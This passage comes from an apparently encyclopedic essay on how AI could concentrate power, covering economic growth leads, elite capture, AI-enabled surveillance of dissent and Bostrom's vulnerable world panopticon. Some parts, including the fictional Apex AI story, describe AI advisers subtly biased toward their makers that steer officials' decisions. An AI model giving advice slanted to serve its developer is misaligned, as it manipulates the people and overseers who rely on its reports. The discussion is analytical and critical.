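| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

The example assumes that both economies follow the same growth law and that each grows only from its own output. They don't trade, and the follower can't copy or steal the leader's technology. Neither runs short of resources such as land, energy or computer chips. The equation makes the leader infinitely large at about *t* = 0.91, which is impossible, and most of the gap between the two opens just before then.

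The follower also never falls further behind in time. It reaches 110 at about *t* = 0.99, only 0.09 later than the leader. If growth slowed as both economies approached a physical limit, the follower would soon catch up. Such a lead therefore gives lasting power only if the leader uses that time to stop the follower or to take something it can keep.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the claim with a different formula, E(*t*) = e^(*t*ⁿ) with *n* greater than 1, in which the leader has a head start on the same curve. With *n* = 2 and a head start of one unit of time, the leader's economy is about 2.7 times the size of the follower's at *t* = 0, 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. The economy never becomes infinite under this formula, but the leader's initial advantage isn't small.

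They also describe ways to make a temporary lead permanent. Whoever is ahead could buy up rare minerals and sites for power plants before others saw their value, file huge numbers of patents, or build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear. 80,000 Hours considers whether the first to claim resources in space could hold them indefinitely, but Hadshar is unsure that this advantage exists, because a later rival might build faster probes.

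According to her profile, a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only if it started with more than half of the world's output, gave up some of the gains from trade, and stopped its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept that a faction inside it might later use the same strategy against the rest of it. No country is close to producing half of the world's output, but a monopoly on advanced AI might bring one closer. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, roughly half of its output, and AI might eventually earn a similar share. Competition between AI companies would make such earnings much harder to reach.

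#### Concentration without growth

Power could also concentrate if AI made the world poorer. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, explores this in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* as a tail risk, an outcome that may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. He thinks the usual worry about whether humans control AI leaves out the question of who controls those humans.

In Carvalho's scenario, governments want economic growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they give AI companies a separate, lenient legal regime. The companies use this advantage to buy up firms in energy, logistics and other industries. For security reasons, governments then bring the companies into the state as partners. The resulting organisations could cut off a country or an unpopular firm from essential software. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, except that the owners withhold the labour.

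This part of the scenario depends on AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. If competitors could cheaply match the best models, no company could cut anyone off. Carvalho also describes two processes that don't depend on this. Elites who no longer need educated workers or large armies would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. People who can't compete with AI might stop learning difficult skills, so human productivity would collapse and they would become even easier to replace. Total output could then shrink.

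The closest precedent Carvalho gives is colonial powers' devastation of indigenous societies. He presents the scenario as a warning about an extreme case, and also thinks AI might create great abundance and freedom. To make the better outcome more likely, he wants competition policy to limit the build-up of economic control, rather than mainly to protect consumers. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, and wants advanced countries other than the United States to develop their own AI.

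#### Whether the poor could demand a share

Ngo expected AI to make the world much richer, and he thought the poor could use their political power to demand redistribution. He doubted that people need economic leverage to win better treatment. For example, Britain gave up the slave trade at great expense, and he thought the moral concerns of elites, backed by public opinion, had done more to end it than any bargaining power the slaves had.

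Carvalho draws the opposite conclusion from a different part of history. He thinks the advanced economies built welfare states, with pensions and public healthcare for workers, partly to stave off socialist revolution. Both accounts could be right about their own examples, but they lead to different predictions for a world in which workers have lost their leverage. In that world, a welfare state that exists only because of fear of revolution would be the first thing to disappear.

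In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi supported Ngo's side by pointing out that retired and unemployed people in wealthy democracies can still vote. Hadshar expected some redistribution too, but she was not reassured. She argued that rich countries already give very little to poor ones, so poor countries might get nothing. People living on state payments also could not strike if the state turned against them. Leaders who no longer need their citizens may gradually stop caring about them, perhaps over a generation.

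Ngo's reassurance therefore depends on poor people keeping their political power, including enough knowledge of what is going on to use it.

### Losing sight of what is happening

Almost nobody wants a handful of people to run the world, and most of today's rich and powerful would lose out too. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people might still fail to unite to prevent it, mainly because events might move too quickly for anyone to respond or because they might not understand what was happening.

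Some of the confusion could arise without anyone intending it. Technology might change faster than people can follow, and companies may have more reason to build AI that makes money or wins wars than AI that helps the public understand the world. Wealthy organisations would also have better data and models, and could run millions of copies of a model on a question that others would have to research slowly.

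Powerful people could add to the confusion on purpose. 80,000 Hours mentions secrecy about what AI can do, AI advisers subtly biased towards the companies that made them, and lobbying tailored to each member of Congress, perhaps with an offer of help in the next election. A company might also create the bias by accident if it trains its AI carelessly.

Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the right to vote. In the future she described in the interview, party officials choose candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, and so end up with candidates the companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the best state payments wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

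Qureshi was sceptical that AI would mislead people so badly. She cited research by Hugo Mercier and others, which found that most people still get their news from mainstream sources they trust and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than many had feared. She also thought that people would expect an AI to be biased about its own maker. Hadshar replied that people will probably get much of their news through AI in future, and that they once had reason to distrust everything on the internet but learned to trust parts of it. Hadshar was also concerned that journalists and judges might have to use AI to keep up with the amount of material.

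AI could just as well make the public better informed, for example through cheap fact-checking, and Hadshar accepts that everything may turn out fine. In her profile, she calls this route the least studied of the three and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration by itself. It matters mostly because it could stop people from noticing and resisting a power grab or a build-up of wealth.

Her profile includes a fictional story in which the routes reinforce one another. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's software. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict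 disaster, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the company's executives could seize the council by force but do not need to.

Much in the story depends on the council having a single supplier. All its AI systems run on Apex technology, and other people's less advanced models can't detect the bias. If the council had bought advice from several equally capable companies, it might have noticed that their forecasts disagreed, unless the companies all benefited from the same decision.

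### What company leaders say

Some of the people who might gain this power have warned about it. OpenAI's charter gives prominent attention to the concentration of power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its current rate. Quartz reported that he thought humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to handle it. The dangers he described included autocracy and a further concentration of wealth.

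In a passage that the blog *soup of numbers and operations* reproduces, Amodei recalled that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt a strong obligation to the society that had made them rich, and regretted that this spirit seemed to be disappearing. He included his own industry, writing that the people leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power."

Critics thought he took too little responsibility for his own role. Quartz took the essay to mean that the prize is too tempting for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down, and noted that venture capital had paid for his platform. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* acknowledges that he called for transparency laws and export controls, but objects that he described the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him had chosen to take part.

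Hadshar had a similar complaint about the whole industry. She told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are trying to be the first to build AI that matches humans, and that some seem to plan to use it for a decisive act of their own, even though a scramble for power is in almost nobody's interest. An executive who gives away power while competitors keep theirs may only strengthen them. Amodei's appeal to generosity would therefore work better alongside something like Carvalho's competition policy, which would apply to generous and selfish companies alike.

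## The view that AI surveillance could keep a tyranny in place

A small group that takes power still has to keep it, which is hard when the people it rules can plot in private. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the news site UnHerd, Bostrom described how AI might help such a group. For a couple of decades governments have been able to collect huge numbers of phone calls and social-media posts, but they could do little with them beyond mapping who talks to whom and assigning analysts to read the emails of people who worried them. AI could analyse everyone's messages at once and estimate what each citizen thinks of the leader. The government could then send each person a different persuasive message.

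Bostrom also imagined adding facial recognition, credit-card records and software that identifies people by how they walk. He thought that if all of this fed one giant model, the government would have a good idea of what each person was doing, thinking and intending to do. A regime that was powerful enough might then "make itself immune to overthrow."

Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI can raise the risk of such a catastrophe long before it matches human intelligence, though they don't estimate how likely one is. They also cite research that found AI surveillance in every major region, under governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies.

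### From a recorded message to a punishment

In Bostrom's scenario, the government collects information, infers from it what people think or plan, chooses whom to target, and then enforces its will on them.

Collecting data is the part of surveillance that needs AI least. Venezuela has spent two decades importing cameras, networks, identity systems and command centres from Chinese firms, according to a report by the think tank Australian Strategic Policy Institute, summarised in Global Voices' *Warning Signals* (2026). By January 2023 about three-quarters of the population had registered for a digital identity card linked to social benefits. The system is fragmented and uneven, but it already gathers far more data than officials could study by hand. In July 2025 the government signed an agreement to develop AI with iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company, and the institute expects this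 to connect the system's separate parts.

AI could also collect information that cameras and wiretaps miss. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build believable posting histories over several months. Protesters come to trust the personas and add them to private group chats, giving the FBI access to plans for when and where people will meet. Encryption gives no protection against this, because the personas can read the messages as members of the chat.

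AI changes inference more than any other part of surveillance. It can identify a face in a crowd or a voice on a recording, and it can read and summarise material that once required an analyst. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese government-aligned operators had used its model Claude to compile dossiers on cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) saw this as an example of AI reducing the time and resources needed to profile people. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but it could not have done so if the operators had used an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run.

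At the targeting stage, a government can try to change people's minds or stop them from acting. The evidence for tailored persuasion is weak so far. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, political scientists who study Chinese censorship. Roberts accepted that AI can be very persuasive, but said studies of tailoring messages to individuals hadn't shown large effects. Tailoring might still matter if it worked on a few important people. Pan doubted that experimental results would carry over to a world where many messages compete for people's attention. She worried more about a future in which people get most of their information from a few AI models, because whoever controlled those models would have a lot of influence.

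Stopping people from acting is more direct. Roberts described a shift in China towards pre-emptive repression, in which the authorities follow people with a history of dissent and try to predict when they will act. Pan pointed out that China was doing this before generative AI, partly with old-fashioned methods, so AI would make an existing practice more efficient.

Enforcement is partly automatic already. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their covid health codes red, so police didn't have to stop anyone at a station. A government could in principle cut off benefits through an identity card in the same way. But imprisoning or shooting people still requires someone to do it. In an essay that Truex quotes, Amodei argues that people's reluctance to carry out inhumane orders limits current autocracies, and that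 AI could remove this limit. That would require machines that guard and fight, whereas tool AI in the narrow sense could carry out most of the first three stages.

### The cost of reading everything

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much labour surveillance used to take. It systematically inspected mail, listened in on critics of the regime and secretly broke into their homes. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so there was about one employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. The number of informers may be too high, since some had several cover names and others never reported anything. At the same ratios, a country of 100 million would need about 570,000 employees and 1.2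 million informers.

Even a force of that size could read only a small part of what people write today. Suppose each of the 100 million people produces 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 English words, in messages, posts and transcribed speech. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or eight people's output, so reading everything would take 12.5 million full-time readers.

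A language model would have to process 100 million × 20,000 = 2 trillion tokens a day. At $0.07 per million tokens, a price from October 2024, this would cost $140,000 a day. Prices change quickly and vary greatly between models, and a government that wanted a model with better judgement might pay ten or a hundred times as much. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for 1.4 billion people, about the population of China.

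| Price per million tokens | Cost per day, 100 million people | Cost per year, 100 million people | Cost per year, 1.4 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.07 | $140,000 | $51 million | $0.7 billion |
| $0.70 | $1.4 million | $511 million | $7 billion |
| $7.00 | $14 million | $5.1 billion | $72 billion |

For comparison, a Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent $198.5 billion on "stability maintenance", or public security, in 2019, more than its official military budget. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) reports this figure in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. At the lowest price in the table, reading everything would add less than half a per cent to that spending. At ten times that price it would add about 4%. It would become a serious expense only at a hundred times that price, when it would add 36%.

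The sum covers a single reading of each day's text. A model that reread a person's previous month every day to notice changes would process about 30 times as much. The sum also leaves out the model's written answers, the analysis of video, and the cost of collecting and storing the data. It assumes the government can get the text, which it often can't if people encrypt their messages or talk outdoors. Pan added that AI is also greatly increasing the amount of text to sort through.

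The calculation's largest omission is the cost of human labor. In Chinese censorship, AI does the first scan and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. According to Law, it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's security costs. The calculation shows only that reading is no longer the expensive part of surveillance. The remaining expense depends on how many people the software flags.

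### A million false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million are plotting against the government, and a test gives the right answer 99% of the time for plotters and innocent people alike. It flags 990 of the plotters and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,000 people, or 999,990. In total it flags about a million people, and only about one in a thousand of them is a plotter.

A police force bound by law can do little with such a list. A flagged person has a 0.1% chance of being guilty, which is far too low for a conviction and, in most legal systems, too low to justify a search. The test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000 if even half of the people on the list were to be plotters. A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, since it would leave about 980 plotters and 10,000 innocents. But both tests are likely to flag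 someone who often jokes about the leader.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this problem limits autocrats too. A regime has to set a threshold for calling someone risky. If the threshold is low, it punishes many innocent people, who come to resent it and learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. If the threshold is high, it misses real opponents. The paper concludes that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", however good the AI becomes.

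That may be true of a perfect police state, but a tyranny can survive with a much less effective one. A large state could review a million names. At ten minutes each, about 21,000 officers could do it in a day, while a Stasi scaled up to the same state would have 570,000 employees. In ten minutes, an officer could rule out some obvious mistakes but not expose a careful plotter. But a regime that doesn't need proof can question everyone left on the list, take away their passports or get them fired.

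People in this example also still have a reason to obey. A plotter has a 99% chance of being on the list and an innocent person a 1% chance, so plotting makes a person 99 times as likely to face punishment. Courts care about how many of the people on the list are guilty, but a government that rules by fear cares more about how much plotting raises a person's risk, and by that measure the test works very well.

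Whether the false alarms cause a revolt depends on how many people they hurt. Pan has argued that Chinese officials have incentives to accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone. She thinks people in several Chinese cities protested against covid lockdowns in late 2022 because the lockdowns had made daily life worse for a large share of the population. False alarms that affect 1% of people might not cause such protests, especially if the other 99% believe the cameras reduce street crime. Roberts added that more accurate AI could strengthen surveillance by causing less resentment.

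The arithmetic also changes when the police already have a list of suspects. Suppose that 10,000 known activists include all 1,000 plotters. The same test then flags 990 plotters and only 90 innocent people, so about 92% of the people flagged are plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen a regime in cases like this. Their objection applies to searching a whole population for plotters the regime doesn't already suspect.

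But 99% accuracy may be out of reach, because frightened people don't write down what they think. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say. He tested the idea with an AI experiment and a dataset on Chinese censorship. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censorship as past censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal what they really think and a government most needs the AI to work.

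Yang found that more data doesn't easily solve the problem, although data from free countries helps. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts call for more research into the flow of data from democracies to repressive states. Law thinks such data helps only in part, because Chinese people who criticise the government at home use puns and code words that rarely appear on Western platforms.

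Officials distort the data too. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that they manipulate any statistic that affects their careers, and that machine learning is very unlikely to fix this political problem. A local official may hide signs of unrest to look competent, or invent them to look vigilant. Intercepted messages avoid some of this distortion because they don't depend on a local official's report. Roberts similarly said that a machine could spare a government from relying on human watchers with their own incentives.

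### Keeping opponents apart

A regime can stay in power without finding every opponent if it can stop them from acting together. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), explains why this can work even when most people hate the government. People who dislike their rulers tend to hide their views while the opposition looks weak, a behavior Kuran called preference falsification. Each of them stays quiet because the government seems to have wide support, and their silence makes that support look even wider to everyone else.

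Kuran set this out in a model. Let *x* be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The person sides openly with the opposition when

F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*).

*F* is what someone gains from being known as a supporter of the opposition, and *f* is what they gain from being known as a supporter of the government. Each rises with the size of that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer someone's public position is to their private one. The benefit of living under a better government doesn't appear, because one person's choice hardly affects who wins. As *S* rises, people with weaker private objections begin to join, which raises *S* again.

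Suppose ten people all want the government gone. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one person is already protesting, the third if two are, and so on up to the tenth. Once the first goes out, all ten end up protesting. If the police detain the second person the night before, the third sees only one protester and stays home, as does everyone after that, so one arrest shrinks the protest from ten people to one. If the police instead frighten everyone into waiting for one more companion, nobody goes out at all.

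Reading messages can help the police find the people who would protest early, and deleting messages can keep others from learning how many people agree with them. Fear of being watched can make people censor themselves even without much actual monitoring. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could be watching any inmate at any time. They call it a bluff that can collapse once people see the system fail, as the cameras in Tehran failed when women kept ignoring the dress code.

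AI could also remove the safety of being in a crowd. If police can identify and punish only 500 people at a protest of 100,000, each protester runs a 0.5% risk, and the risk falls as the crowd grows. But if software can identify every face in a recording, the police can keep making arrests for months. Russia already uses surveillance footage to punish people for small acts. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner who wrote "No to War" on buildings. The authorities identified him from footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom.

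The East German case shows that knowing who the activists are isn't enough to keep a regime in power. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* (1989), on 1 June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members. It considered 600 of them leaders and about 60 the "hard core", and it listed several of the 60 by name. It also admitted that a new group appeared for every one that dissolved. Less than eight months later, a crowd stormed its headquarters in Berlin. On Kuran's theory, the Stasi lacked knowledge of the millions of other people who were hiding their opinions.

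Bostrom's giant model is supposed to supply that knowledge. According to a discussion of Kuran's idea in the online magazine Persuasion, revolutions would surprise nobody if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. AI might reveal those preferences, but only to the government. Citizens would know no more about one another than before, while the rulers would learn which groups were close to revolt and could pay them off or arrest their likely leaders.

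People might respond by keeping their opinions out of private messages too. They would then lose the chance to find out that their friends agreed with them, so surveillance can keep opponents apart even when the government learns almost nothing from it.

A government in this position would be well protected against planned revolts but still vulnerable to sudden ones. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, and he fell 16 months later. In Kuran's model, a minor shock can bring down a regime that looks secure, because many people are waiting for others to act first. During China's lockdown protests in 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which people understood even though there were no forbidden words for censors to find. A ruler who can't see such a revolt coming has to break up the first crowds quickly, and needs people willing to do it. Lian (2026) argues in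 *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance doesn't remove this weakness, because a regime's enforcers can shirk, disobey or change sides.

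## The view that surveillance may be needed to prevent catastrophe

A police force that watched everyone could catch people planning a massacre as well as people planning a protest. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers whether humanity might one day need such a force to survive the technologies it invents. When he wrote it, he already had in mind the danger he described to UnHerd four years later, that AI might make a regime immune to overthrow.

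### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Balls can't be put back, because there is no way to un-invent a technology.

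Bostrom's main example supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, some of the students it shut out would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In the more hopeful version of the story, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, and the authorities execute anyone they find with the forbidden materials.

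The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop almost every individual or small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
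2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when countries think their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from either. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

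### Four types of vulnerability

The story of easy nuclear bombs illustrates a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Most cities would probably escape destruction if the weapon were a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions.

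In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states have both the means and a reason to devastate civilisation. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, nuclear submarines helped to keep the peace because neither superpower expected to destroy all of the other's submarines in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived almost unharmed, and fear of such a strike could have been enough to start a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a similar worry about AI that tracks submarines. Bostrom also mentions a race to build superintelligence, in which a developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose its lead to someone more reckless.

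In a Type-2b vulnerability, huge numbers of people each do slight damage because they have an incentive to, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe without the need for any powerful actor. One example is a hypothetical "worse global warming", in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

Type-0 is an unexpected accident caused by people who are cooperating and believe the benefits of what they're doing outweigh the risks. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets," a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because one of its ingredients, lithium-7, contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it wouldn't.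 Nine years earlier, the safety of the first nuclear test had depended on a calculation, which turned out to be right, that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

### Why restraint and better motives are not enough

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance.

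Restricting technology in general would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and the permanent stagnation it would cause is an existential catastrophe by his own classification. A more selective approach, which he calls differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, governments could discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers and fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He recommends this, but it mainly delays the danger and offers no lasting answer to a weapon that stays much easier to build than any defence against it.

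Changing people's motives looks weak against Type-1 threats because a small number of attackers may be enough to cause devastation. In a world of eight billion people, devastation means 1.2 billion deaths. If everyone who wants to attack succeeds once, the number of attackers needed is 1.2 billion divided by the average number of deaths per attack.

| Deaths that each attacker can cause | Attackers needed for devastation |
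|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone alive | 1 |

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people. Reducing the number from 8,000 to 4,000 would make no difference in any row of the table, and reducing it from 2,000 to 1,000 would help only in the first row.

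He estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be, so the number of attackers needed is about equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude (factor of ten). Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between half of the residual and all of it, a band of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude. If the number needed could lie anywhere in a range of *k* orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in this band is 0.3/*k*, which is 10% for a range of three orders of magnitude and 5% for a range of six.

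Better motives could do more in some other cases. Perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use a weapon when it is new, and their employers can screen them. If a few powerful states became more peaceful, a first strike would be much less likely. But Bostrom doubts that altruism would prevent a Type-2b disaster. He guesses that half the world's people would take a slightly harmful action to save themselves less than 1% of their income. If they became twice as altruistic and held out until the saving reached 2%, that would help only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

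The remaining options are policing, mostly for Type-1 threats, and global governance, mostly for the two kinds of Type-2 threats. Some threats would require both. If one person with a germ could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, so some authority would have to make it comply.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an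 explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until officers need them for an investigation. Other software and people watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, the AI sends an anonymous clip to 100 random citizens, and the police see it only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

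The AI in this scheme is a tool even in Karnofsky's narrow sense, but the scheme would be impossible without it, because watching everyone all day would take more officers than there are people.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. The $140 is hypothetical, and he gives no source for it. For eight billion people it comes to $1.12 trillion a year, which is close to 1% of world output but could be slightly more or less depending on how one measures output. Only 38 cents a day would have to cover each person's tag, data transmission, storage and analysis, and a share of the officers' wages. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall, because it could almost eliminate many kinds of crime.

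A cruder policy would be to imprison anyone who seems more than 1% likely to try to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. If the world had 8,000 plotters, that ratio would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, so the test could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000. A test that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag 80 million people.

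A surveillance system that missed 80 plotters could still keep a tyrant in power, since 80 scattered opponents can't overthrow a government. But if each of them could kill 100 million people, 80 would be far more than enough to devastate civilisation. Surveillance therefore has to be much more accurate to prevent this kind of catastrophe than to keep a regime in power, and a government trying to build the protective system would probably have the means of tyranny before it could provide that protection.

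### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that others may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the arguments against, because he considers them well known. He doesn't judge which side is stronger or conclude that anyone should build the panopticon.

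The immediate steps he suggests are much smaller. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain biology laboratories and keep better track of dangerous materials. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers wouldn't need their own machines.

Many people have nevertheless read him as an advocate of the panopticon. After he gave a TED talk in Vancouver, an Oxford student newspaper reported that he had suggested fitting everyone with freedom tags. In Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, he replied that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and acknowledged "massive risks". He said he was pointing out that mass surveillance might be the only way for people to survive a black ball.

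The misreading is understandable, because his summary for policymakers states that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the dangerous invention exists. He also argues against waiting for a threat to appear. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

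He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on every part of life. People who thought everything they said was on the record might become bland and cautious. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a note, he considers rulers who kill much of their own population once an AI police force can suppress any resistance and robots can do the work. He thinks such rulers would usually have less reason to kill, since the police would already keep them in power and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a high standard of living.

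### Whether the cure is worse

Bostrom's own objection, that surveillance could lead to permanent tyranny, is more serious than it first appears, because humanity could recover from the devastation he defines but not from a permanent tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a devastating attack, one such attack in ten would end civilisation for good, and surveillance would prevent them all. Surveillance would then reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If it also added a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, it would increase existential risk overall, even though it removed a 10% chance of a disaster that might kill over a billion people.

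Bostrom replies that a careful project started in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, by making it unnecessary for a frightened government to build something worse during a crisis. He adds that engineers might design the system to work only when several independent parties give permission, and to show each official only the information they need. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice. It depends on the parties staying independent, and they may not if one leader can replace the people who run them.

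His argument doesn't require the new authority to be legitimate either. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. Efforts to prevent catastrophe could then begin with the kind of power grab that others fear AI will make possible.

A government that can stop dangerous research may prefer to keep the results for itself. In the real history behind the thought experiment, Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and the United States responded by building them.

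Surveillance might also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. More surveillance could produce more such people, which would seem to justify even more surveillance. Ćirković would rather limit totalitarian movements and deradicalise the people they have damaged.

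A novel is weak evidence for how large this effect is. If Bostrom's estimate is right, the size of the residual also matters less than one might expect, since doubling it would raise the risk by roughly 5 or 10% and halving it would lower the risk by about as much. Ćirković replies in part that even Type-1 attacks probably require some minimum number of people working together, and that a smaller residual would at least provide more time. He doesn't accuse Bostrom of promoting tyranny, and he reads Bostrom's measures as growing more severe only as the threat does.

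### Few attackers and better defences

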